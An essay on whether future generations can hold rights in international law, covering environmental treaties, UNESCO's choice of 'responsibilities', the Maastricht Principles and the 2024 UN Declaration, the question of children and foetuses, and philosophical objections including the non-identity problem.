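# Future generations as rights-holders in international law

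## Rights, duties and interests in international law

Future generations are the people who do not yet exist but will. Since 1945, states have referred to them in international texts, including treaties on whaling, climate change and radioactive waste, nearly always to ask living people to act with later ones in mind. Lawyers disagree about what these references mean legally. Some argue that future generations hold rights, as living people do. Others accept that states have duties about the future but deny that future people have a right to see them fulfilled. On the most cautious reading, governments need only consider the interests of later people before they decide.

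Suppose that a state buries radioactive waste in containers that will last about 300 years. The waste will then leak into the groundwater, and people living in the valley above will fall ill. The officials who approve the site know this, and they know that nobody now alive will be among the sick. Lawyers can describe what the state has done wrong in three ways.

If a leak endangers the people of a valley, the state may have breached their rights. They have a right to life and health, and the state owes them a duty not to endanger either. Being a rights-holder means being owed such a duty and being personally wronged when it is breached. *Revisiting the Doctrine of Intergenerational Equity in Global Environmental Governance* (Collins, 2007) adopts a similar definition, under which a person has a right when the law treats protecting that person's interest as a reason for imposing obligations.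 Rights normally come with remedies, so the holder, or someone acting for the holder, can demand performance and complain of a breach.

The state may instead have breached an objective duty, which binds it without giving any particular person a right to its performance. A law against destroying ancient monuments imposes such a duty, since the monument has no rights and no single citizen holds the claim. John Austin, a nineteenth-century English legal philosopher, called such duties "absolute" and gave as examples duties toward society or humankind at large. The American international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss is the best-known advocate of rights for future generations, but in *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"* (1997) she conceded that one could follow Austin and speak only of obligations. If the duty is objective, the officials broke the law on the day they approved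 the site, regardless of who later lives in the valley.

The mildest charge is that the state failed to consider an interest. Here the law governs how officials decide, so they must find out what a leak would do to future generations and give that harm some weight. If they do so honestly and still choose the site, they break no rule.

People who write about future generations often shift between describing rights, duties and interests. In his 2013 report to the General Assembly, *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations*, the United Nations Secretary-General set out the well-known objection that people who do not exist cannot possess anything, including rights, and that where there is no right there can be no duty. The report's reply is that a duty can exist without a corresponding rights-holder, and "thus" future generations can be bearers of rights. This conclusion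 does not follow, because if duties can exist without rights-holders, the state may have an objective duty about the waste even if the unborn hold no rights.

### Who holds rights, and where the law comes from

International law began as law between states, and states are still its main rights-holders. If waste leaks across a border, for example, the neighbouring state can complain on its own behalf. Peoples also hold some rights, above all the right to self-determination. Individuals hold rights under human rights treaties, nine of which the United Nations counts as core. Under these treaties, states now owe duties directly to individuals, including their own citizens.

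Under most environmental treaties, the parties owe their obligations to one another, so a state that breaks one wrongs the other parties. The people the treaty is meant to benefit do not gain a claim merely because the text mentions them.

A lawyer who wants to show that a rule of international law exists usually starts from Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the article directs the judges to treaties, custom and general principles of law. A treaty binds the states that join it. Custom binds states generally, and it arises when they consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. General principles are ideas common to the world's legal systems, such as good faith.

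Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, judges interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and in light of its object and purpose. That context includes the preamble, the introductory paragraphs in which states explain why they are making the treaty, and many references to future generations appear there. A preamble creates no obligation by itself, but it can lead judges to prefer one reading of an ambiguous article over another.

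Much of what diplomats and scholars cite on this subject comes from outside those three sources. UN General Assembly declarations, such as the 2024 Declaration on Future Generations, are soft law, which sets out norms without binding states as a treaty does. These declarations can still be evidence of what states accept as law, and they sometimes prepare the ground for a treaty. Expert restatements, such as the Maastricht Principles of 2023, have less authority because no government has agreed to them. Basson and colleagues, who belonged to the group that drafted or explained the Principles, present them as both a clarification and a "progressive" development of existing law, so readers have to work out which parts are existing law and which are new.

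In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. An advisory opinion states the law on request. It has no defendant and isn't binding as a judgment is, but courts and governments take it seriously. The judges wrote that anyone applying the law of armed conflict to nuclear weapons must take account of "their ability to cause damage to generations to come". They also described the environment as the living space of human beings, "including generations unborn", and said that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. A year later the Court reaffirmed the passage on the environment in a binding judgment between Hungary and Slovakia.

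In Brown Weiss's reading, the Court's 1996 opinion "arguably" recognised the interests of future generations and an obligation to consider them, but only in relation to nuclear weapons. Judge Christopher Weeramantry went much further in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, arguing in dissent that the Court should see itself as trustee of the rights of future generations, much as a domestic court protects an infant who cannot speak. In his 1996 dissent, he added that these rights were already part of international law. The majority did not adopt his argument in either case.

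### How the unborn entered the texts

The United Nations Charter of 1945 opens with a determination to save "succeeding generations from the scourge of war". Bustami (2022), in *The Legal Relationship between Present and Future Generations*, finds the earliest reference to future generations in an environmental treaty in the preamble to the 1946 whaling convention, where governments recognised "the interest of the nations of the world" in safeguarding whale stocks for future generations. In this wording, the interest belongs to the nations, and future generations are the intended beneficiaries.

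Modern environmental law dates from the Stockholm conference of 1972. In the first principle of their declaration, the states that met there proclaimed a "solemn responsibility" to protect and improve the environment for present and future generations. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development (the Brundtland Commission) gave the idea its most familiar form when it defined sustainable development as development that meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs.

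Principle 3 of the 1992 Rio Declaration does contain a right, but it is a right to development. States must fulfil it so as to meet equitably the developmental and environmental needs of present and future generations, which makes future generations' needs a limit on a right that others hold. According to Bustami, developing countries wanted the right recognised, and developed countries resisted but eventually accepted it because the reference to future generations tempered it.

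The Stockholm and Rio declarations are soft law, but the 1992 UN climate convention is a binding treaty that mentions future generations in both its preamble and its operative part. Under Article 3(1), the parties "should protect the climate system for the benefit of present and ...". This is the firmest of the early climate and biodiversity texts, though it uses "should" rather than "shall", which treaty drafters normally use to create a strict obligation. The biodiversity convention of the same year mentions future generations in its preamble and in its definition of "sustainable use", neither of which creates an obligation by itself.

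The 1997 joint convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste requires its parties to strive to avoid actions whose reasonably predictable effects on future generations would exceed those permitted for the present one. This objective duty is fairly exact because it applies today's safety limits to effects on later generations. However, parties need only strive to meet those limits, and the convention gives future generations no claim.

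The German scholar Reinhard Bartholomäi identified at least 35 international legal texts, dating up to 1995, that mention the interests or concerns of future generations. But a 2013 United Nations report concluded that most such references were in preambles and that no binding instrument "specifically" committed states to protecting future generations. The word "specifically" matters because the climate and waste conventions do contain operative clauses on future generations, although those treaties are about other subjects.

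### UNESCO's choice of the word "responsibilities"

In November 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. Pedro Cegonho, a Portuguese parliamentarian who reported on the subject to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, quotes its main commitment, which gives the living a responsibility to ensure that the "needs and interests" of present and future generations are "fully safeguarded" (Cegonho (2024), in *Safeguarding human rights for future generations*). This commitment refers to the interests of future generations but does not give them a right.

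In 1994 experts met at the University of La Laguna in Tenerife, under the auspices of UNESCO and the Cousteau Society, a marine conservation group, and drafted a universal declaration of the human rights of future generations. The Cousteau Society also gathered more than 1.5 million signatures for its own proposed bill of rights. *Future generations and international law* (Agius, Busuttil and colleagues, 1998) describes how UNESCO's Executive Board, specialists and non-governmental organisations commented on the La Laguna text, which was then substantially revised and given a title that referred to responsibilities. In July 1996 another group of experts, meeting at Taormina in Sicily, criticised the terminology and concepts of the revised draft.

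That account of the drafting gives no reason for the change of title, so any explanation is partly inference. The best clue is probably a meeting of international lawyers in Malta in September 1994. The programme that convened it had supported a guardian for "the rights of unborn generations" since 1987. According to Agius and colleagues, the lawyers agreed that the interests of future generations need protection, that the living have responsibilities toward them, and that future generations should be represented now, but the reported agreement does not mention rights. Agius and colleagues also remark that debate on future generations tends to become controversial when it turns to the rights of the unborn. Governments could commit themselves to "responsibilities" without first deciding whether someone who does not exist can hold a right.

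A declaration of responsibilities could also gain wider acceptance than one of rights, for both political and cultural reasons. Brown Weiss acknowledged that the rights of future generations, if they are group rights, may raise difficulties for countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Collins cites the legal scholar Jason Morgan-Foster's view that the basic concept in Islamic, Jewish, Hindu, Confucian and other cultures is duty, rather than rights as in the West.

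The choice of "responsibility" over "duty" gave states more discretion. Collins quotes the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a responsibility, unlike a duty, lets the responsible party choose how to reach a goal that someone else has set. A state with only a responsibility toward the people of the valley can nearly always point to something it did for them, so a critic will struggle to prove a breach. Even so, the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2024), which brings together the heads of UN organisations, observed that duties to the future still commonly take the form of present-day responsibilities and obligations.

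Governments have referred to the rights of future generations in a binding treaty. The stated aim of the Aarhus Convention of 1998, which covers environmental information and justice, is to protect "the right of every person of present and future generations" to live in an adequate environment. But the rights that people can use under the treaty, to obtain information, take part in decisions and go to court, belong to the living public.

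### Brown Weiss's planetary trust

Brown Weiss set out the fullest theory behind these texts in a 1989 book, *In Fairness to Future Generations*. It borrows from the trust, an arrangement in English and American law by which one person holds property for the benefit of another. The trustee manages the property but may not run it down at the beneficiary's expense. In this theory, the property is the Earth, with its natural and cultural resources. Each generation is both beneficiary and trustee, so it may use what it inherited but must look after it for those who come next. Intergenerational equity is the principle that each generation holds the Earth in trust and must pass it on in fair condition.

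Brown Weiss divided intergenerational equity into three principles. Conservation of options requires each generation to preserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so that later generations can solve their own problems and pursue their own values. Conservation of quality requires each generation to leave the planet in no worse condition than it found it. Conservation of access requires each generation to give its own members equitable access to what earlier generations left, and to preserve that access for later ones.

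Burying the waste most clearly violates the principle of quality, because the valley's groundwater will be worse than it was. It may also violate the principle of options, if the state seals the site so that nobody can retrieve the waste when better methods arrive. The principle of access draws attention to people alive today. Brown Weiss observed that poor neighbourhoods often become dumping grounds for toxic waste. If the state picks the valley because its present inhabitants are poor, they are the first people it fails.

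It is doubtful how far this theory had become law by 1997. Brown Weiss pointed to a 1995 report by legal experts for the UN Commission on Sustainable Development, which adopted the trust and all three principles, and to the opinions of Judge Weeramantry. These show that the idea had influence, but expert reports and separate opinions do not make law under Article 38(1). One of Weeramantry's opinions, from 1993, also cited Brown Weiss's own book. The Court as a whole did not invoke the principle in the nuclear tests case.

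Another question is whether the trust protects each generation as a group or the individuals in it. Brown Weiss assigns rights to future generations as groups, and asks that each generation pass the environment on "in balance, in no worse condition than it was received". The officials could use the phrase "in balance" to argue that contaminating one aquifer was justified by decades of nuclear electricity that spared the same descendants a hotter climate. If the state has duties only to a generation as a whole, that argument is worth considering. But if each inhabitant of the valley has a right to safe water, a benefit to everyone else does not by itself justify the contamination.

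## Who belongs to a future generation

Someone living some 300 years from now will belong to a future generation on any definition. It is harder to classify cases such as a five-year-old, a foetus, or a child that a couple may or may not have. International law has no authoritative definition that would settle these cases, as Basson and colleagues acknowledge, so the Maastricht Principles and the UN Declaration each have their own definition.

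### The two definitions

The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) define future generations as those "that do not yet exist but will exist and who will inherit the Earth", including "persons, groups and Peoples". In the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), heads of state and government describe them as all those "that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". A 2022 paper from the President of the General Assembly used very similar wording five months before the experts adopted the Principles.

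The phrase "do not yet exist", used in both texts, excludes everyone now alive, including newborns. "But will exist" excludes people who might have been born but never are. The Declaration omits the second phrase, but this makes little difference because only people who come to exist can inherit a planet.

Neither the Principles' definition nor the Declaration's has an end date, and the preamble to the Principles mentions people born "many centuries in the future". Basson and colleagues cite a UN estimate that more than 10 billion people, more than are alive today, will be born before 2100, most of them in countries that are now poor or middle-income.

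Brown Weiss assigned rights to generations as groups. The Principles include "persons, groups and Peoples" in future generations, so each future person also belongs to the protected class as an individual. The Declaration refers only to generations and leaves open whether individuals within them count separately.

### Testing the definitions

A baby who will be born next year belongs to a future generation today and will leave it at birth, when she acquires the human rights of the living. Stephen Humphreys, a critic of the discourse on future generations, objects that it never makes clear where the present stops and the future starts. Nolan (2024), in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts*, reports Peter Lawrence's reply that people are always entering and leaving childhood too, yet the law still gives children rights. Lawrence seems right, because a boundary can be clear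 even if people cross it constantly, and most births can be dated.

The Commentary's example is a resident of Mumbai at the end of 2180. Nobody can name this person, but a place and a date are enough to identify a class of people. Basson and colleagues argue that if today's conduct will foreseeably deny those residents their fundamental rights, people alive today have human rights obligations to them. The example answers the objection that future generations are too vague to protect, but it does not show that people described this way can hold rights. That depends on other arguments, including the non-identity problem (the puzzle that a policy which changes who is born seems to leave nobody worse off). Describing people by place also fails if rising seas empty Mumbai before 2180, because the description will then fit nobody, even though the descendants of today's residents will be living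 elsewhere.

Descendants of an Indigenous people come under Principle 1 both as individuals and as members of a people. Basson and colleagues want the definition to cover groups because they expect present disadvantages to pass down to particular descendants, and they think lawyers could already litigate for the descendants of Indigenous Peoples in a given region. The phrase "do not yet exist" fits a people awkwardly, because the people exists now and may well exist in 2180 with different members. Because of this continuity, a people can go to court today to claim its land and language in its own name, and members born later will benefit without anyone having to prove that the unborn hold rights. Principle 11 relies on the same continuity when it requires states to protect Indigenous institutions and languages for the benefit of present and future generations. In the Declaration, states promise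 to protect the rights of Indigenous Peoples but do not mention peoples in its definition of future generations.

Some people will exist only if others choose to have them. According to Basson and colleagues, the Principles cover people who will exist, not people who merely "ought to exist". A couple who decide against a second child therefore wrong no one. If they have the child, that child belonged to a future generation all along, although nobody could have known it. Because a child who is never born inherits nothing, the Declaration leads to the same result.

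This rule has the uncomfortable consequence that if a war or an engineered disease ended humanity, it would violate no future person's rights, because there would be no later generations. Principle 9 requires strong precaution against irreparable harm to the Earth's ability to sustain human life, but if that harm were total, the only victims would be people already alive.

Basson and colleagues recognise a right against the prevention of births only for national, ethnic, racial or religious groups. Preventing births within such a group in order to destroy it is genocide, and the group has a collective right against this. Because the right belongs to a group that already exists, it does not give any unconceived individual a right to be born.

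### Children and future generations

Neither definition covers a five-year-old child. Basson and colleagues treat living children as present rights-holders who deserve a special say because they are closest in time to future generations. Principle 7 also obliges states not to undermine the rights that today's children will have as adults. The Declaration is less clear, because in one commitment states refer to "present and future generations, including children and youth", which could place children in either group.

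Some definitions include children who are alive today. John Knox, a former UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and the environment, has suggested that a future generation is everyone who will be alive at a chosen date, such as 2100. That could include today's five-year-olds, who would be nearly 80. Sigrun Skogly, who sat on the steering group behind the Maastricht Principles, has used the term for both people not yet born and today's children once they grow up.

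Nolan criticizes courts and litigants for switching between these meanings without noticing, or without explaining why. In a Colombian case about deforestation in the Amazon, the young claimants argued at length that they were a future generation, and the Supreme Court agreed in passing without giving reasons. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had failed to protect "future generations of the authors' community, including the six named children", but elsewhere in the decision it appeared to treat the children and future generations as separate groups. An Ontario court was more careful and defined future generations as people who do not yet exist.

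South Korea's Constitutional Court gave another example in its August 2024 ruling on the country's climate law. According to the *Korean Climate Litigation Decision Analysis Memo* (2024), the judges observed that future generations have little part in democratic politics, quoting a 12-year-old complainant who could not vote as an illustration. She will be an adult by about 2030, before the years 2031 to 2049, for which the law had set no emissions targets, but someone born in 2060 will never have a vote on targets for those years.

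Litigators have good reasons to put children forward. A child is an identifiable person whom courts and newspapers can focus on, and can often show a personal interest in the outcome, which an unborn person cannot. But Nolan argues that both children and future generations lose when judges treat them as one group. Children's rights exist to protect people who are children now, often from urgent harms such as poverty. If judges stretch those rights to cover every long-term concern, they risk turning them into "future generations rights by other means" and overlooking children's present needs.

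Future generations lose out when judges can decide a case on children's rights, because the judges then never have to work out what, if anything, the state owes to people not yet born. The law on children's rights is also poorly suited to that question, since lawyers have hardly considered how to balance the interests of a living child against those of a child of the next century. Those interests can conflict. In the valley, a vault that lasted 3,000 years would protect far more unborn people than one that lasted 300, but the money for it might come from a school that the five-year-old needs this year. A court cannot weigh those claims against each other if it treats both as claims of "future generations".

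In its 2023 general comment on the environment, a non-binding guide to the children's rights convention, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child did not settle who belongs to a future generation. Canada had asked it to deal only with living children, and France had objected that the convention does not mention future generations. The Committee quoted a child who said "we are the future generations" and also wrote of children "constantly arriving", but did not define how the two groups relate. Nolan, who sat on the advisory board for the comment, found this part unsatisfactory.

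Daly (2023), in *Intergenerational rights are children's rights*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same confusion. She worries that when lawyers take "future generations" to mean people yet to be born, they overlook the children alive today who stand to suffer. In her account, children link the living and the unborn, and fairness between generations should begin with them.

Daly's case is largely practical. Every state except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in decisions that affect children. The UN committee that monitors the convention treats this partly as a procedural rule that requires officials to gather evidence about the effects on children before they act. A government that skips this step has already broken the rule, so nobody has to prove that harm will occur decades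 from now. Many governments seem to skip it. Daly cites a UNICEF finding that, of 103 countries with new or revised climate plans, only 34% had "child sensitive" ones. Daly also observes that surprisingly few climate cases rely on the best interests principle, even when the claimants are children.

Daly's approach seems stronger for climate change over the next few decades. A child who is five now will be 29 in 2050, and a policy that protects her will also protect many people born in the meantime. The approach is much less useful for nuclear waste. No child alive today will be living near the site when the containers leak, so officials could assess the best interests of every child in the country, find no harm, and approve it. The people who live there later need a rule that applies to them directly, so Nolan's insistence on distinguishing children from future generations matters most in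 cases like this.

### The foetus and abortion

The phrase "do not yet exist" does not specify when existence begins. Basson and colleagues say that under international human rights law a person's existence begins at birth. Fons Coomans, another member of the steering group, assumes the same when he tells readers, in a quotation published by Maastricht University, that future generations do not exist because "they have yet to be born". But if existence begins at birth, a foetus that a woman will carry to term does not yet exist but will, so it meets the definition in Principle 1 as fully as the resident of Mumbai does.

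This has already come up in litigation. According to the Climate Litigation Database, one of the South Korean climate complaints had 62 plaintiffs under the age of five, including a foetus nicknamed Woodpecker. University College Cork describes this as the first time a foetus was a claimant in a climate case. Woodpecker was born before the Court ruled, so by then he no longer belonged to a future generation in the Maastricht sense.

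If people not yet born have human rights, opponents of abortion can argue that a foetus, which is closest to birth, should have a right to life. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* lists this misuse among the dangers of recognising such rights. Chiu (2026), in *The Impact of Abortion Laws on the Rights of Future Generations*, shows how a court's ruling on whether a foetus is a legal person may in turn influence how judges treat future generations in climate cases, because neither foetuses nor future people have been born. Nolan notes that one reason lawyers prefer living children as claimants is that this lowers the risk of unintended effects on reproductive rights.

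The drafters dealt with the danger in Principle 4(c), which provides that nothing in the Principles recognises a right of embryos or foetuses to be born or obliges anyone to give birth. It also bars anyone from using the Principles to justify interfering with the bodily autonomy of people who can become pregnant, including their decisions about abortion. Basson and colleagues add that no human rights body has found voluntary abortion incompatible with human rights. The preamble to the children's rights convention mentions protection of the child "before as well as after birth", which they read as referring to health care for pregnant women that also benefits the child once it is born.

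Aguocha (2025), in *Fetal and Abortion Rights Under the Maastricht Principles*, argues that a text written to protect future generations contradicts itself when it denies foetuses any legal protection. He proposes a baseline of protection that would give way to the mother's interests where the two conflict. The objection fails because the Principles aim to ensure that whoever comes to exist can enjoy human rights, not to bring future people into existence. For example, a right to clean water once born does not include a right to be born. Aguocha also overstates the denial, since Basson and colleagues accept that human rights law extends some safeguards to foetuses in certain circumstances.

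The phrase "do not yet exist" does little to answer the worry about abortion. If existence begins at birth, a foetus counts as a future person. If it begins at conception, as many opponents of abortion believe, a foetus is already among the living. "Will exist" answers the worry better, because a foetus that is never born never belonged to a future generation and so had no rights under the Principles for an abortion to violate.

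Even "will exist" offers no protection to a woman who continues her pregnancy. Suppose that her drinking leaves her son with a lifelong disability. He will exist, and the harm will follow him after birth. In Principle 27, Liebenberg and colleagues give every person a duty to respect the human rights of future generations, and a prosecutor could use that duty to police her conduct. This is not far-fetched, since Chiu reports that women in the United States have already faced prosecution after miscarriages and stillbirths. Only the explicit protection of bodily autonomy in Principle 4(c) blocks the move. (Readers should check which copy they are using, because the July 2023 edition mistakenly prints a paragraph from Principle 2 in its place.)

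Like the rest of the Principles, Principle 4(c) does not bind courts, so a national court could recognise rights for future generations without adopting the safeguard. The Declaration has no equivalent clause, but its signatories mostly promised to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations, which gives opponents of abortion less basis for an argument than a list of rights would.

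## Whether people who do not exist can hold rights

Philosophers have two main doubts about whether future people can hold rights. The first is that people who do not exist cannot have anything, including rights. The second, the non-identity problem, is that a policy that seems to injure later people often also determines which people will exist. How serious these doubts are depends partly on what a right is.

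### The will theory and the interest theory

Under the will theory, a right is a kind of control over someone else's duty. A lender has a right to repayment because she can demand the money, sue for it or let the borrower off. Defenders of the theory include the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the political philosopher Hillel Steiner. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains, the theory excludes rights for distant generations against the living, because people born after everyone now alive has died can never control what the living do. For example, people born centuries after a waste site is approved can't sue or forgive the officials who approved it, because those officials will be dead.

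Under the interest theory, which Joseph Raz and Matthew Kramer defend, a right protects some part of the holder's well-being. The holder need not be able to demand or waive anything, but her interest must be a good enough reason to place someone else under a duty. Future people will have an interest in clean water, so this theory leaves room for their rights. However, it doesn't establish them, since the interest must still be weighty enough to justify the duty, and the people do not exist yet.

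Babies are also a problem for the will theory, because they cannot waive or enforce rights. A will theorist can answer that the baby's guardian holds the right, or that the baby merely benefits from other people's duties. Neither answer fits the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes the child the rights-holder. International human rights law seems closer to the interest theory.

The philosopher Bertram Bandman raised a related objection, that a usable right requires someone in a position to claim it. Partridge (1990) replies in *On the Rights of Future Generations* that other people can make the claim. A grandparent can leave money in trust for the education of grandchildren not yet born, and a United States law of 1916 requires the National Park Service to keep its land "unimpaired for the enjoyment of future generations". The trust is the better example, since the parks law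 may impose only an objective duty on the Service.

### The non-existence objection

Griffith's *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time* describes non-existence as the most common reason for denying that future people have rights. In 1981 the American philosopher Richard De George argued that future generations cannot now bear anything because they do not now exist. He thought this followed from the present tense of the verb "to have". Ruth Macklin argued in the same year that rights belong to actual persons and not to possible ones. She wrote that even if such people will exist one day, their rights cannot exist before they do. Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek wrote in 2001 that "unborn people simply cannot have anything."

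Griffith reconstructs the argument that these writers share:

1. Future people do not exist.
2. Anyone who does not exist cannot hold a right.
3. Therefore, future people cannot hold rights.

The second line of argument rests on the more general principle that nothing can have a property or stand in a relation unless it exists. A right is a relation between its holder and the person who owes the duty, so people who do not exist cannot hold one.

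Suppose a man buries a bomb under a school, with a timer set for 150 years. When it explodes, it kills a class of children. Beckerman and Pasek, who use a similar case, agree that the bomb harms people but deny that it violates anyone's rights, because the children did not exist when the man planted it and so had no rights then.

One can accept that the children have no rights today and still reject this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the objection needs a further premise, that only rights which exist now can limit what people may do now. Without that premise, the bomber has a duty now because of rights that will arise later. The children will have a right to life once they are born, the explosion will violate it, and the bomber can avoid violating it only by not burying the bomb.

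There is little reason to accept the extra premise that an act can violate only rights that exist when the act is done. If a builder walls up faulty wiring in a school and it electrocutes an eight-year-old pupil ten years later, nobody would accept the defence that the pupil had not been born, and so had no rights, when the builder did the work.

Griffith gives a more radical reply, that future people do exist. Under eternalism, a theory of time that a number of metaphysicians defend, past, present and future are equally real. Someone in 2180 exists at another time, much as someone in Mumbai exists at another place, and she has her rights at that time. Earl, in *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations*, instead accepts that future generations do not exist and that nobody can have obligations to the non-existent, and concludes that the living have no moral obligations to future generations.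 Lawyers probably don't need to settle this dispute, since the reply from later rights requires only that the children will exist and will have rights when they do.

Campos, in *The Rights of Future Persons Under Attack*, finds a difficulty in that reply too. A right should correspond to a duty, as a creditor's claim corresponds to a debt. But the bomber is dead before the children have any rights. Their actual wishes may also differ from the interests he could have predicted. Campos concludes that only rights held by present persons avoid this difficulty.

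This matters less in international law, because the duties fall mainly on states, which outlive their officials. The state that buried the waste may well still exist when people in the valley fall ill, and then its duty and their rights will exist at the same time. No one needs to predict those people's wishes in detail to know that they will not want to drink contaminated water.

De George, Beckerman and Pasek also argue that nobody can have a right to something that is impossible to provide, so if the oil has run out by 2180, nobody born then can have a right to it. Beckerman and Pasek compare this to a child whose toy another child has destroyed. The owner may be entitled to compensation, but he no longer has a right to that toy. Griffith answers that the relevant time is when the person with the duty can still act, and governments today can still leave some of the oil in the ground. This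 seems right. A custodian who burns a painting he was holding for an heir cannot argue that, since the painting no longer exists, he never had a duty to keep it.

### Feinberg's argument from future interests

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that the beings that can have rights are those that have interests or can come to have them. People may have a duty to maintain the Taj Mahal, for example, but they do not owe it to the building, which has no wishes or aims and so no welfare of its own. A dog does have a welfare, and a trustee who manages money left to a dog acts for the dog's sake.

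Feinberg then argued that the law can protect a person's interest before he has it. If a father leaves property to his unborn child, the law holds the property for the child. The child's right is a placeholder for the one he will have later, and it lapses if he dies before birth. Many courts also let a child, once born, sue for a prenatal injury caused by negligence.

Feinberg thought it just as certain that people will exist in the distant future as that any particular foetus will be born, though those people are further away in time. He was more troubled that nobody knows who they will be. He compared them to shadowy figures seen far off. An observer who can tell that the figures are human has a duty not to throw bombs in their direction, even without knowing who they are or how many there are. Whoever is alive in five centuries will likewise need fertile soil and fresh air, and Feinberg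 thought that was enough for it to make sense to say they have rights.

These rights depend on their holders coming into existence. Feinberg conceded that future generations have no interests now, and he could find no reason to think they have a right to be brought into existence. If all of humanity converted to a religion that forbade sex, and so died out, he thought this would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights. The Maastricht definition has the same consequence.

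Feinberg showed that the idea of rights for future people is coherent, but this does not establish that such rights exist. To argue that they do, he relied on the moral judgment that the living owe it to later people to protect the environment for their sake. Someone who wants to conserve forests purely out of love for forests could accept his whole analysis of rights and still deny that future people hold any.

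The comparison with distant figures is also imperfect, because those figures already exist and will be the same people whether or not anyone throws a bomb. In 1978 the philosopher Thomas Schwartz argued that future people are different because today's policies help to determine who they will be.

### The non-identity problem

The British philosopher Derek Parfit developed this argument most fully in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He began by noting that each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month earlier or later, a different child would have been born. Anything that changes when people conceive, or with whom, therefore changes who exists.

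Ordinary policies affect which people are born, and they do so on a large scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births. Most of those children would very probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home. A change in how a country produces its energy affects far more people, because it changes where they work and live and whom they meet.

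*Justice Unconceived* (2002) compares two policies for natural resources, Depletion and Conservation. Under Conservation, the world of 2200 generally resembles the present one. Depletion benefits people alive today very slightly, and most people would think it wrong to choose it. Suppose that lives can be scored, so that any life above 0 is worth living and a life at 50 is decent. In 2200 people will score 80 under Conservation and 30 under Depletion. A government chooses Depletion, and a woman called Ines, born in 2170, has a life that scores 30. Parfit's reasoning then runs as follows:

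1. Depletion changes people's jobs, homes and journeys, so couples meet and conceive at different times than they would have under Conservation.
2. Over several generations these changes spread until the two policies lead to entirely different populations. Ines exists only because the government chose Depletion.
3. A policy harms someone only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
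4. Under Conservation, Ines would not have scored 80. She would never have existed, and someone else would have had the life that scored 80.
5. Her life is worth living, so Depletion has not made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. It has not harmed her.
6. The same reasoning applies to everyone else alive in 2200.
7. If a policy can wrong people only by harming them, Depletion has wronged none of them.

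The result looks even worse for Ines if she relies on a right. Campos describes a future person who will be born only if somebody violates her right. If the government respects Ines's right by choosing Conservation, she will never be born. It seems that either nobody can respect the right or she never had it. Parfit also considered whether such a person would waive her right. If Ines is glad to be alive, she may not regret the policy that led to her birth, and so might waive the right.

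Parfit thought it made no moral difference whether a choice affects who will exist, so he did not conclude that Depletion is acceptable. He illustrated his view with two medical programmes. One tests pregnant women for a rare condition and treats the foetus. The other tests women before they conceive and advises those with the condition to have treatment and wait at least two months before conceiving. The two programmes would prevent the same disability in about the same number of children, but there is money for only one. If the government cancels the pregnancy tests, some children will have a disability that doctors would have cured, whereas if it cancels the preconception tests, the children with the disability would otherwise never have existed. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, although only cancelling the pregnancy tests leaves particular children worse off.

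The non-existence objection can apply where the non-identity problem does not, as the school bomb shows. If the man buries it secretly, it will hardly affect who is born over the next 150 years. The children would have lived anyway, and the explosion makes them much worse off. The nuclear waste site is more like Depletion. Building it brings jobs and roads and may drive some families away, so after 300 years probably nobody in the valley would have existed without it.

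Some philosophers accept the conclusion of Parfit's argument. According to Campos, David Boonin holds that even parents who conceive a blind child when they could have conceived a sighted one instead do nothing wrong. Others, such as Rahul Kumar, argue that an act can violate people's rights without harming them. FitzPatrick, in *Climate Change and the Rights of Future Generations*, argues that future people's rights bind the living despite the non-identity problem, but admits that this requires revising some common assumptions about rights.

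### Harm measured against a threshold

Lukas Meyer, a philosopher who works on justice between generations, revises the idea of harm so that a policy can harm someone by causing her to exist below a minimum level of well-being. If the minimum is 50, Depletion harms Ines because it leaves her at 30, even though she could never have had a better life. Simon Caney, a political theorist, treats human rights as a minimum of this kind and holds that a policy wrongs people when it foreseeably puts them below it.

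This fits human rights law well. A woman without safe drinking water does not usually have to prove that she would have had some if history had gone differently. It also answers the point about waiver, because Ines can be glad that she exists and still complain about the condition the government's policy left her in.

Campos's puzzle, that nobody can respect Ines's right except by preventing her existence, is harder. But promises can work in a similar way. Someone who makes a promise he knows he can't keep wrongs the person he makes it to, although she would have had no claim if he had said nothing. He should not have created a claim he could not meet. Similarly, a government could have a duty not to bring about a population whose basic rights it has already made impossible to fulfil.

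The threshold account also has a problem. If Depletion left people in 2200 at a level of 55 instead of 30, it would harm none of them on this account, even though the people born under Conservation would have had much better lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thief who steals a rich man's new convertible. The owner is still far above any plausible minimum, so the thief has not harmed him if harm always means falling below one.

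One repair is to count an act as harmful if it leaves someone below the minimum or makes an existing person worse off than he would have been. The theft then counts as harmful, because the owner would have existed anyway. The people at 55 still do not count as harmed, because they would not otherwise have existed.

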